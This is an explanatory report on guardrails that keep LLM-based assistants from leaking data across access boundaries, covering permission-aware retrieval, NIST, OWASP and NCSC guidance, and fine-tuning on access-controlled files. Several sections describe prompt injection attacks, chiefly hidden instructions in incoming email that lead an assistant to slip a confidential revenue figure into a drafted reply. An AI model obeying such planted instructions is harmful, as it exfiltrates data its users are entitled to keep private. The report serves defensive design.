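# Technical guardrails that keep AI models from revealing data across access boundaries

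## Access boundaries and how a language model can cross them

An access boundary separates the data a person may read from the data they may not. Organisations set thousands of these boundaries across their file stores, mailboxes and databases, and ordinary software has enforced them for decades. Assistants built on large language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) make the boundaries harder to enforce, because a single assistant may search most of an organisation's data and answer any member of staff. A guardrail is any technical control inside or around such a system that limits what it takes in, reveals or does.

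In this section's example, a small firm employs an analyst and an HR manager and runs one AI assistant for all staff. Only HR may read the salary file, which is stored in the HR folder. An outsider can reach the firm only by emailing its employees. Neither the analyst nor the outsider should learn what is in the salary file, but they could get at it by different routes, and a control that blocks one route may not block the other.

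### Permission checks in ordinary software

A file's access control list (ACL) records who may read or change it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes enforcement as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard needs to know who has permission, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove their identity. If either is missing, the guard can't protect the object. In software, the guard's decision is a deterministic check, meaning a rule that always gives the same decision on the same input. No one can guarantee that a language model's judgment will be this consistent.

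Few organisations write access lists person by person. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator grants permissions to roles, such as HR manager, and then assigns people to those roles, so a new hire in HR can open the salary file on their first day. Permissions can also end up wider than anyone intended, for example when somebody shares a folder with the whole company and forgets about it. This is called oversharing. The system that checks access can't correct it, because it relies on the list.

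Saltzer and Schroeder give eight design principles, four of which apply directly to assistants. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and therefore a foolproof way of identifying where every request comes from. It also calls for caution in reusing the results of earlier checks, because permissions change. Fail-safe defaults start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake in a rule that grants access locks out someone who complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people lets them in and may go unnoticed. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share, such as an assistant for the whole staff, because any shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them.

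A program that acts for more than one party can pass every check and still do harm. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were stored. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

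Every part of that chain worked as designed. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, when the user's were the ones that mattered. A confused deputy is a program like this compiler, which someone leads to use its broad rights on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. Having the compiler reject certain file names fails because some users legitimately need access to that directory, and it holds other sensitive files besides the billing file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy's own solution is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user must give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write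 to it.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve this problem, so a firm's existing ACLs probably won't be enough when it adds an assistant. Hardy's user destroyed a file, while the worry with an assistant is mostly that it will read one. But the assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it has broad rights of its own and takes requests from people with narrower rights.

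### One question through a retrieval assistant

Suppose the analyst asks what the firm pays its engineers. Using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the assistant searches a document store for relevant passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into six stages, from the original sources to the delivered response. The system can lose the asker's identity, or the permissions to compare it with, at nearly every stage.

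Long before a user asks a question, an ingestion program reads the firm's files and cuts each into chunks, passages that the search index stores as single units. It then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industrial deployment, explains that files are chunked because retrieval models match short, coherent spans more reliably than long documents. The paper lists the source article and the chunk's position as the minimum information that accompanies each retrieved chunk. This minimum doesn't include who may read the chunk, which is fine where every user may read every article. In the example firm, however, an index with only this information would contain the salaries but not the salary file's ACL, which would stay on the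 file server.

Engineers can copy document permissions into the search index, but Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. Search indexes do not natively understand the access control lists (ACLs) in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The ingestion program therefore has to work out who may read each file, including through rights inherited from its folder, and store that information with the text. The program reads files under its own account, and a common mistake is to let that account read every site in the organisation. Microsoft's engineers also warn that if the program records a group's name and no later step works out who belongs to the group, files may be exposed to the wrong people without anyone noticing. The copied permissions can also become outdated, so if HR moves someone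 to another department and revokes their access to a salary file, that person may still find it through the assistant until the next ingestion run.

When the analyst asks a question, the assistant converts it into an embedding too and looks for the nearest chunks. Nearness measures only relevance, and the most relevant text for a question about engineers' pay is quite likely a row of the salary file. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI in large organisations, says that many company RAG systems begin as relevance engines, and that similarity search may surface material that an application's ordinary permissions would hide.

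To filter results by permission, the search needs the analyst's verified identity, but software often drops it because the assistant's server contacts the search service with its own credentials. Early preview versions of permission filtering in Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, returned all documents if the application presented its service key and sent no token for the user. This violated the principle of fail-safe defaults. Since November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, a query without a user token returns only public documents. The service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and 32 per file in one of Microsoft's other storage systems, and it may not enforce permissions beyond those limits.

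Access-aware retrieval returns only chunks that the user may read. Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a small working version for medical records. They generated 40 fictional patient profiles, gave one class of user access to all of them and another class access to three, and kept a separate database linking each document to its permitted readers. When asked for the symptoms of two patients, the system gave the full-access user both answers. It gave the restricted user one answer and advice to ask a colleague with fuller access about the other patient. The model could not reveal the missing profile because it never received it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a two-level scheme and 40 records prove little about how the system would work in a hospital. Their system also searches first and checks permissions afterwards.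 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this order the easiest to build and the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model.

Whatever the search returns goes into the model's input as text, along with the developer's instructions and the question. A salary row looks like any other row to the model, which often has no list of permissions to check. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four open-source runtimes, the software that connects a model to chat channels and tools, and found that none passes the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do. One of them, IronClaw, tracks a stable identifier internally, but its adapter discards it just before the text reaches the model.

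Telling the model who is asking may not help much, since a guardrail still has to act on that information. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that hold one person's memories and answer other people's questions, kept the evidence and questions fixed and varied only what Qwen3-8B was told about the asker: nothing, a name, or a name plus a list of the owner's contacts and how close each was to the owner. In all three settings, the model disclosed what it should have withheld in 94 to 98% of cases. Qwen3-8B is small, and a stronger model could well do better.

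The last point where a system can lose track of identity is when it delivers the answer, because the person who asks is not always the person who reads it. Suppose the HR manager has the assistant draft a reply to the outside sender. The manager is allowed to read the salary file, but the person receiving the reply is not. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue from cases like this in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a system must check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction, including recipients.

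A model can also reveal restricted data without retrieving any documents. Many firms fine-tune a model, which means they continue its training on their own documents. If those documents include HR's pay policies, an employee outside HR may get the model to reproduce the policies, word for word or in paraphrase. The system then has no retrieved text to filter, and the trained model contains no record of which user may see which fact.

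### Leaks to the user and exfiltration to outsiders

These cases involve two kinds of failure. In a leak to the user, the user obtains data they are not allowed to read, as when the analyst learns a colleague's salary. In exfiltration to an outsider, data that the user is allowed to read leaves the system and reaches someone who should not have it, as when salaries from the HR manager's session end up in the outside sender's inbox.

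A user can cause a leak without meaning to. If the index carries no permissions, an ordinary question about pay is enough to expose a restricted file. The answer may disclose protected information without repeating the file's exact words. Xu and colleagues count reconstructing protected knowledge as disclosure, and Saltzer and Schroeder had already raised the case of a salary file whose owner permits averages but no individual figures, and the worry that someone might work out individual salaries from the averages. User pressure covers deliberate attempts to talk the system into revealing data through claims, urgency, role-play or repetition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls any attack by the system's main user a direct prompting attack. Direct prompt injection is the narrower case where that user adds their own instructions to the more trusted ones from the application's designer.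 An attacker may not need injection to extract text already in the model's input. NIST notes that database rows supplied only for a general summary can come out in detail when the user simply asks.

Exfiltration usually involves a third party who never interacts with the assistant directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will later read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and would act on text there that the user could not see. Email is even more convenient for the attacker, who can send the text straight to the victim.

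The weakness lies in how the models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model only predicts what text comes next and has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and Hardy's analysis fits, because the HR manager supplies the authority, the outside sender supplies the instruction, and the model cannot reliably keep the two apart.

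Data can leak even when the system correctly checks the permissions of the person asking. Bhatt and colleagues describe a case in which a hidden instruction in an incoming email leads an assistant to look up a confidential revenue figure and disguise it as an innocent detail in the reply it drafts. The mailbox's owner reads the draft, sees nothing odd and sends it. The leak was possible because the system retrieved anything the owner could read. They propose retrieving only what the recipient may also read, or asking the owner for explicit consent.

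What an attacker can obtain therefore depends on whose session they reach. With access-aware retrieval, a malicious email to the analyst can expose only the analyst's files, while the same email to the HR manager could expose the salary file. The attacker may also work at the firm. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a co-author can plant hidden text in a shared document, so the analyst could in principle get the salaries through the HR manager's assistant.

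### Four places to put the guard

The firm can enforce the boundary before the model runs, with access-aware retrieval that uses a deterministic check to keep the salary file out of the analyst's session. It can also train or instruct the model to judge what each person may learn. The model will sometimes answer a request that the system should deny, which is a false permit. It will also sometimes deny a request that it should answer, which is an over-refusal, as when the HR manager cannot get a figure from HR's own file. Finally, the firm can use an output filter to check each of the model's answers or outgoing requests before release.

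The remaining place to enforce access boundaries is on the data as it moves. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its labels forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "putting strings on information", and they knew of one system, ADEPT, that gave each new file the highest classification found among its inputs. Under such a rule, the HR manager's draft reply would inherit the salary file's HR-only label, and the mail program would not send it outside the firm.

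## What NIST and other bodies ask deployers to do

The firm's IT staff would probably look for official guidance before deciding where to put the guard. In the United States, most of this guidance comes from NIST, in several overlapping documents, some still drafts. Nearly all of it is voluntary for a private firm. Most of it covers AI systems in general, so the firm has to work out how it applies to one salary file.

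### The AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF; NIST, 2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that design, deploy or use AI. It groups the work under four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the setting in which a system will run and what could go wrong there), measure (assess the risks) and manage (decide what to do about each risk). Each function has subcategories that briefly state outcomes. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation evaluates and documents a system's security and resilience. Because the framework covers everything from CV screeners to chatbots, it is too general to specify whether a deployer should check permissions before or after a search.

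NIST is revising the framework, but the revision may not change much for data access. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, none of which concern access controls.

NIST's companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), is more specific. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions against them. Its section on data privacy (2.4) deals with facts about individuals. A model may reveal personal data that it memorised during training, or combine scattered sources and correctly infer facts that nobody disclosed. The section doesn't cover the simplest case in the example firm, where the assistant retrieves a current file and shows it to the wrong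 colleague.

NIST's section on information security (2.9) covers direct and indirect prompt injection. NIST notes that researchers had already shown how attackers could use indirect injection to steal proprietary data, which is how an outsider could get the salary file. On defences, NIST says only that conventional security practices may need to adapt.

The advice itself is in section 3, a long series of tables of suggested actions. Each has an identifier that begins with its function (GV for govern, MP for map, MS for measure, MG for manage). These are the actions that bear most directly on access boundaries:

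| Subject | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Access | GV-6.1-007 | List the third parties that have access to the organisation's content, and the approved providers |
| Access | MP-2.1-002 | Test how data flows through the system, including original sources, transformations and decision criteria |
| Access | MS-2.7-005 | Measure the reliability of content authentication methods and access controls |
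| Privacy | MP-4.1-001 | Periodically monitor AI-generated content for privacy risks and deal with any exposure of sensitive data |
| Privacy | MP-4.1-009 | Use methods that detect personal or sensitive data in output |
| Privacy | MS-2.2-002 | Document how provenance data interacts with privacy; consider anonymisation and privacy output filters |
| Privacy | MG-3.1-001 | Apply the organisation's own controls, such as filtering of inputs and outputs, to third-party AI |
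| Testing | MP-2.3-005 | Plan regular adversarial testing |
| Testing | MS-2.7-001 | Use established security measures to assess threats such as data breaches, bypass and extraction |
| Testing | MS-2.7-007 | Have a red team (testers who play the attacker) try prompt injection and other attacks |
| Testing | MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning has not weakened security controls |
| Testing | MS-2.10-001 | Have a red team check whether the system reveals confidential, personal or proprietary information |
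| Testing | MG-3.1-003 | Reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it or adding retrieval |
| Monitoring | MS-2.5-006 | Regularly review guardrails, especially when circumstances are new |
| Monitoring | MS-2.7-004 | Choose metrics for how well security works, such as the number of unauthorised access attempts |
| Monitoring | MS-2.7-009 | Regularly verify that security measures still work |
| Monitoring | MG-4.1-002 | Set up monitoring after deployment and evaluate how effective it is |

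The list includes little about access control because NIST's working group took up other subjects. NIST says that the actions primarily address the group's four subjects, which were governance, content provenance (records of where content came from and how it changed), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The phrase "access controls" occurs only once in section 3, in MS-2.7-005, where NIST treats such controls as a way to support content provenance.

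MP-2.1-002 is probably the most useful of these actions for the example firm. An engineer testing the data flow would follow a row of the salary file from the HR folder through ingestion and search into the model's input, and would see where the file's ACL is lost. NIST doesn't say what should happen at that point. MP-4.1-009 has a different weakness, which is that a detector that recognises salaries will flag them in both the analyst's answer and the HR manager's, because the text is the same. The detector must also take into account who is reading. MG-3.1-003 is easy to overlook, but it matters if the firm tests a model first and connects it to the file store later, because the original test would not have included the salary file.

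### Security controls that name a mechanism

The firm has to look for mechanisms in an older and much larger NIST document, SP 800-53, which catalogues security and privacy controls for computer systems of every kind. US federal agencies must apply a baseline set of these controls, and many private organisations do so by choice. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the same controls provide a common technical foundation for managing risks to AI systems, whose security depends heavily on the IT infrastructure they run on. Five of the controls match steps on the salary file's route to a reader.

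AC-3, access enforcement, requires a system to enforce the permissions the organisation has approved. The firm's file server already does this for the salary file, and the search index needs to do it too because it holds a copy of the text. But AC-3 doesn't specify whose permissions to check. If administrators have approved the assistant's own account to read the HR folder, every check will pass, as with Hardy's compiler, while the analyst reads the salaries.

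AC-6, least privilege, helps with this because it applies to processes acting on a user's behalf as well as to users. When the assistant answers the analyst, it acts on the analyst's behalf. The analyst's job doesn't require the salary file, so the natural reading is that the assistant should have no access to it in that session. But a firm could also decide that the assistant's task is to answer all staff, and it would then need access to nearly everything.

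SC-7(10), an optional addition to the control on network boundaries, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests as often as it sees fit. The firm would have to inspect outgoing mail and web requests, and it might plant a dummy salary file to test whether a hidden instruction can get the file out of the network. These measures would not stop the analyst from seeing the salaries, because the analyst reads them on the firm's own network.

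SI-10, input validation, requires an organisation to check the inputs it names, for example for length, format or permitted values. The control is partly meant to keep an interpreter from running data as commands, but language models don't separate the two, as David C pointed out for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Although the firm can reject a malformed email or strip invisible text from it, validation can't filter out an instruction in ordinary English. A stricter version, SI-10(5), restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That might well keep the outsider's instructions away from the model, but the assistant would then be unable to read mail from customers.

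SI-15, output filtering, requires the organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content. This is simple enough for a program that prints payslips, but an assistant's expected output depends on the question and the reader, so the organisation would have to define it for each kind of reader before filtering.

NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, where a breach would do serious harm, includes AC-3, AC-6 and SI-10 but omits SC-7(10) and SI-15. A firm that adopts only this baseline has rules about who may read the salary file but lacks the two controls that deal most directly with what an assistant sends out.

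### The unfinished overlays for AI

An overlay adapts a selection of SP 800-53 controls to a particular technology. It can change their wording, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI, numbered IR 8605, and a good one could specify whose permissions AC-3 and AC-6 refer to when an assistant fetches a file. NIST offers the overlays as a starting point and does not require organisations to use them.

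In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) proposes an introductory volume and four overlays: A for predictive AI, B for generative AI, C for AI developers and D for agents, which are systems that pursue goals with limited human supervision. Only overlay A has draft content. It covers two use cases, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Neither system has to answer questions from staff with different permissions. The example firm's assistant belongs under B, or under D if it can send mail by itself. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reported that NIST's earlier concept paper gave an enterprise copilot as an example of an agent, so overlay D may fit the firm's assistant closely.

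NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2e2025, which also defines direct prompting attacks. It maps the attacks in the taxonomy and their mitigations to SP 800-53 controls, identifies which controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and tailors the controls to each use case. It will presumably use the same method in the later volumes. Because no current defence stops every injection, AI 100-2e2025 suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed whenever a model reads untrusted input. They might then use several models with different permissions, or let the model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

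The outline's example controls include AC-6 and SC-7(10). A list of candidates includes AC-3, SI-10, SI-15 and a control on tagging personal data with the purposes for which an organisation may use it, which is a simple form of data label. Under the draft guidance for AC-6, "users, services, models, and pipelines" should have the minimum access rights. Following this would at least make the example firm write down what the ingestion program and the assistant may read, separately from what each employee may read. But the stated aim is to make the model available only to authorised people, and every employee of the firm is authorised to use the assistant.

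The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to issue a draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST moved the first drafts to that year's third quarter, April to June 2026, and expected to finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026 the project's page still listed no draft later than the outline. On 20 October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep their old wording, so a reader looking for this guidance has to search under both names.

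### The draft Cyber AI Profile

The NIST document closest to the firm's problem is also a draft, IR 8596. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, note what AI changes about each, and propose a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Under PR.DS-10, on protecting data in use, they write that AI "always has the potential to leak sensitive data" that it can access. They add that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it trained on and the data it can reach when it answers. By that rule, the firm should guard its assistant as closely as the salary file, even though everyone uses the assistant.

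Megas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two retrieval services. One queries a database in SQL, so its designers can tightly control what it fetches and shares. The other searches by meaning, which makes its results harder to control. The comparison slightly understates how much control designers have over semantic search. They can't easily predict which chunks will be most relevant to a question, but access-aware retrieval can still keep the salary file out of the results. The entry has top priority for organisations securing their AI systems, but the column for those organisations describes the problem without recommending a remedy. The next column, for organisations that use AI in cyber defence, recommends reducing the sensitive data in prompts, redaction, output filtering, pattern detection and access control.

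Two entries on identity and permissions come closer to addressing the confused deputy problem. Under PR.AA-02, Megas and colleagues recognise that a model or agent may have access to data that its user typically would not. They advise organisations to bind the agent's identity to its credentials with cryptographic signing and mutual authentication. This makes it hard for an impostor to pose as the assistant, but it doesn't give the file server a way to distinguish the analyst's requests from the HR manager's. Under PR.AA-05, they advise giving AI agents their own permissions, limited to what their role needs. If the assistant's role includes helping HR, it needs the salary file, so the firm could follow both entries and the assistant could still show the salaries to the analyst.

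Reviewers sent NIST more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in May, proposes much more detailed advice on agents. Organisations would give agents minimal and preferably short-lived access, send models less data, treat all external content as untrusted, and run a robust check before every tool call or sensitive action. The essay also covers policy-based output filters, a second confirmation for high-risk actions, and logs that link an agent's actions to the user's request. In the example, the outsider's email would count as untrusted on arrival, and the assistant could not send a reply until the request had passed a check.

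The same essay raises zero trust, an approach in which a system trusts no user, device, model or agent by default and validates every request in context. That could also stop the analyst's question, as long as the context includes who is asking. The team proposed all this for discussion and preferred to add the material to selected entries rather than give agents their own section.

NIST had planned to publish the next draft in 2026. In mid-November the project, by then called the *Cyber SI Profile*, was still listed as "Reviewing Comments".

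### OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, is more direct than NIST about where a check belongs. Its 2025 list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. OWASP doubts that there is any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection.

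Two later entries in OWASP's list are more relevant to the example firm. The sixth risk is excessive agency, meaning that a model can do more than its job requires. OWASP advises running the model's tools with the permissions of the user who asked, and having the systems behind those tools authorise each request, so that the model never decides what is allowed. The eighth risk is weaknesses in embeddings and the indexes that store them. OWASP recommends indexes that take account of permissions and keep different groups' data apart. If the firm did both, the index would carry the salary file's ACL and the search would run with the analyst's permissions. Megas and colleagues cite OWASP throughout their draft, but the item they take from this list under PR.AA-05 is the third, on supply chains, which has much less to do with access permissions.

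David C's article for the NCSC assumes that prompt injection will remain possible. It recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and puts less weight on trying to keep malicious text away from the model. In the simplest case, a model that reads email from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. The article also recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, and warns that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. The firm could apply this advice by letting the HR manager's assistant open either outside email or the salary file in a given session, but not both.

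The two bodies give complementary advice. OWASP's advice on permissions keeps the salary file from the analyst, but it helps less when the HR manager, who is allowed to read the file, opens a hostile email. David C's advice is meant for that case, but it helps little when an employee asks an ordinary question of an index that stores no permissions.

### Where to enforce the boundary, and to what standard

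OWASP gives the clearest guidance on where to enforce the boundary, placing the check in the search index and in the systems behind the model's tools. SP 800-53 requires access enforcement but lets the organisation decide which component performs it. The draft Cyber AI Profile proposes checks at almost every stage without ranking them, and the Generative AI Profile suggests testing the data flow but does not specify where to put the check.

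None of these documents specifies how well a guardrail must work. In GV-1.3-002, NIST asks organisations to set their own minimum thresholds and review them before approving a deployment. It links that action to the risks of weapons information, false content and violent or hateful material, but not to data privacy or information security. In August 2026 NIST released a draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations without relying on one-size-fits-all tests, so the draft is unlikely to supply a common pass mark.

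A common threshold would be hard to set. A leaked salary does far more harm than a leaked canteen menu, and NIST cautions that current pre-deployment tests may be unsystematic or may not match the conditions in which people use a system. A single percentage could also mislead. If an assistant wrongly answers 1% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an analyst who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anyone setting a useful threshold would therefore have to specify how many attempts the tester makes, and also how many of the HR manager's legitimate requests the assistant may refuse. The firm can hold a deterministic check to a simpler standard. The analyst's search should never return the salary file, and even one failure means there is a bug to fix.

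## The view that the model should never receive what the user may not read

If the salary file never enters the model's input or training data, no prompt from the analyst can make the model reveal it. This is the argument for restricting access before data reaches the model, and it holds however the model behaves. The model could still guess an engineer's pay from public surveys or work it out from files the analyst may read.

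Bhatt and colleagues want a deterministic check wherever an organisation's data enters a model. They regard input scanning, output filtering and privacy-preserving training as probabilistic, which leaves an attacker some chance on every attempt. Their best argument is that the text of a request may not show whether the sender is allowed to have the answer. An email asking for Project X's revenue may contain the same words whether it comes from the mailbox owner's manager or from a stranger. An access check can separate the two because it uses the sender's identity, but a scanner that examines only the text can't. Data loss prevention tools, which look for patterns such as card numbers in outgoing text, also can't determine who may read the source.

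### Training data and conversations with several people

Bhatt and colleagues propose that an organisation give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it. Under this rule, a model fine-tuned on all of the organisation's files could go only to someone with access to all of them, and it may have no such person.

The firm therefore has to choose documents and users together. Bhatt and colleagues draw a graph with documents on one side, people or groups on the other, and a line for each permission. A safe choice is a biclique, a set of documents and a set of people in which every person has a line to every document. Suppose all 50 employees may read 1,000 general documents, and the three in HR may also read 200 HR documents. One biclique joins all 50 employees to the 1,000 general documents, and another joins the three HR employees to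 all 1,200 documents. Everyone could use a model built on the first biclique, but it would contain nothing from HR's files. A model built on the second would be more useful to HR, but the other 47 employees would not be allowed to use it.

If an administrator names the intended users, software can scan the ACLs and keep the documents that all of those users may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most lines. No known method finds it quickly in every case, so their software uses a shortcut. It takes each distinct ACL as a candidate group, collects every document the whole group may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's own files. In the example, counting lines would select the all-staff model, so HR would have to request its own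 model.

Another option is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. But HR's pay policy may appear in hundreds of related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues think protecting all of them together would damage the model too much for practical use.

They leave changes in permissions to future work, and these are awkward to handle with trained models. If an employee moves out of HR, the firm can end that person's access to the HR model. But if HR restricts a document after training, the model has already learned from it, so the firm must either retrain the model or withdraw it from everyone who can no longer read the document.

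Applied to conversations, the same principle leads to participant-aware access control. If the HR manager asks for a reply to an email that copies in a third person, the assistant may retrieve only what all three may read. In a shared document, it may retrieve only what everyone with access to the document may read. If no fine-tuned model is open to all the participants, the assistant uses a public one. An assistant that sends mail by itself must leave out anything that a participant may not read, because the exception for explicit consent applies only to assistants that show their drafts.

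This would stop the attack in which a hidden instruction disguised a revenue figure as a meeting date, but it would seriously hamper ordinary use. Outsiders can't open the firm's internal files, so an assistant answering customers would have only public material unless staff kept giving consent. People who see the same consent request all day may well stop reading it. The request would also have to name the source file, because the draft alone would show only an innocent date. With the file named, the manager would probably notice that a reply about a meeting drew on a revenue report.

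### How to build access-aware retrieval

Engineers have to decide when the software checks permissions and where it gets them. Five designs are common, and most working systems combine two or three.

Most simply, an ingestion program can copy each file's permissions onto its chunks, so every chunk of the salary file would be labeled "HR only". The search service can then check permissions without contacting the file server, but its copy is only as recent as the last ingestion run. A file that mixes open and restricted passages gets one set of permissions for all of them.

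A pre-filter checks permissions before the search. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* gives an example with two documents, one on paid holidays and one on revenue. The application asks SpiceDB, a permission service, which documents a user called Kim may view. It then passes their identifiers to the vector database (which stores the embeddings) as a search filter, so the database ranks only chunks from those documents. When Maheshwar deletes Kim's permission for the holiday document and repeats a question about paid holidays, the model replies that its context doesn't mention them.

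With a post-filter, the database returns the nearest chunks regardless of permissions, and the application drops those the user may not read before it calls the model. Maheshwar recommends a post-filter when most results are likely to pass, and a pre-filter when the collection is large and few results would pass. Listing everything a person may read also takes more computation than checking a handful of results.

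The firm could instead build a separate index for each group. The analyst's question would go to an index with no HR chunks, so a coding error in a filter could not expose them. For an employee with two roles, the system would search two indexes and merge the results.

Finally, the software can check permissions live, by querying the file server or a permission service when the user asks a question. Both of Maheshwar's versions do this, which is why the change to Kim's access took effect immediately. Maheshwar works for AuthZed, which makes SpiceDB, and reports that OpenAI uses the company's products to secure 37 billion documents for 5 million users of ChatGPT's connectors to outside data. If so, live checks are feasible at a much larger scale than most firms need.

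| Design | Speed | Extra storage | Search quality | When a revoked permission takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLs copied onto chunks | Fast, with no outside call | A short list per chunk | Depends on when the filter runs | After the next ingestion run |
| Pre-filter | Good if the user may read a small share; long permission lists slow it down | Little | Good, if the index handles filters well | Immediately with a live list; otherwise after ingestion |
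| Post-filter | Good if most results pass | Little | May leave too few chunks, or none | Immediately with a live check; otherwise after ingestion |
| Separate index per group | Fastest search | A copy of each chunk for every group that may read it | Good | Immediately if a person leaves a group; after an index update if a file's ACL changes |
| Live check at the source | One or more extra calls per question | None | No effect on ranking | At the next question |

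A sensible combination is to pre-filter with copied ACLs and then check the few remaining chunks live. Revocations take effect at once because the live check catches them. New permissions take effect only after the next ingestion run, but that delay exposes no data.

In all of these designs, ordinary software makes the access decision. *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues) describes a system that relies on language models instead. It retrieves chunks, then uses models' readings of the text and logos on each document to decide who may see it. On 167 project posters from six Belgian organisations, with added labels such as "confidential", the system made the right decision 93% of the time (92% for text-based control, 78% for images). This could help with files that have no ACLs, but it is a poor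 substitute for existing ACLs because a wrong decision can put a forbidden chunk into the model's input.

### When filtering leaves too little

Suppose the analyst may read 15% of the chunks in the index, and a chunk's rank is independent of whether the analyst may read it. The search returns the 20 nearest chunks, and a post-filter removes the forbidden ones. On average, 20 × 0.15 = 3 chunks remain. The chance that none remain is 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04, so about one question in 25 reaches the model with no chunks. If the developer wanted five chunks in the input, the filter would leave too few about 83% of the time. To leave 20 permitted chunks on average, the search would have to return about 133.

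Small groups get worse search results. SurrealDB, a database company, tested filtered vector search on 1,000 documents, only ten of which belonged to the smaller of two customers. If a document's rank didn't depend on which customer owned it, the top 20 would contain none of those ten about 82% of the time.

Chunks often don't pass or fail independently. Those from the same file share an ACL, so they pass or fail together. If the top 20 consist of five chunks from each of four files, an average of three still pass, but the chance that none do rises to 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Permissions also vary by subject. When the analyst asks about pay, nearly all of the nearest chunks will probably come from the HR folder, and the one page on pay bands that everyone may read could rank 200th. When the analyst asks about their own work, almost everything may pass. The average over all questions can therefore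 look acceptable even when questions on one subject nearly always fail.

An empty result doesn't leak anything, although a model with no documents may make up an answer. The software can keep searching until it has enough permitted chunks, which takes longer, or it can filter by permission before it searches.

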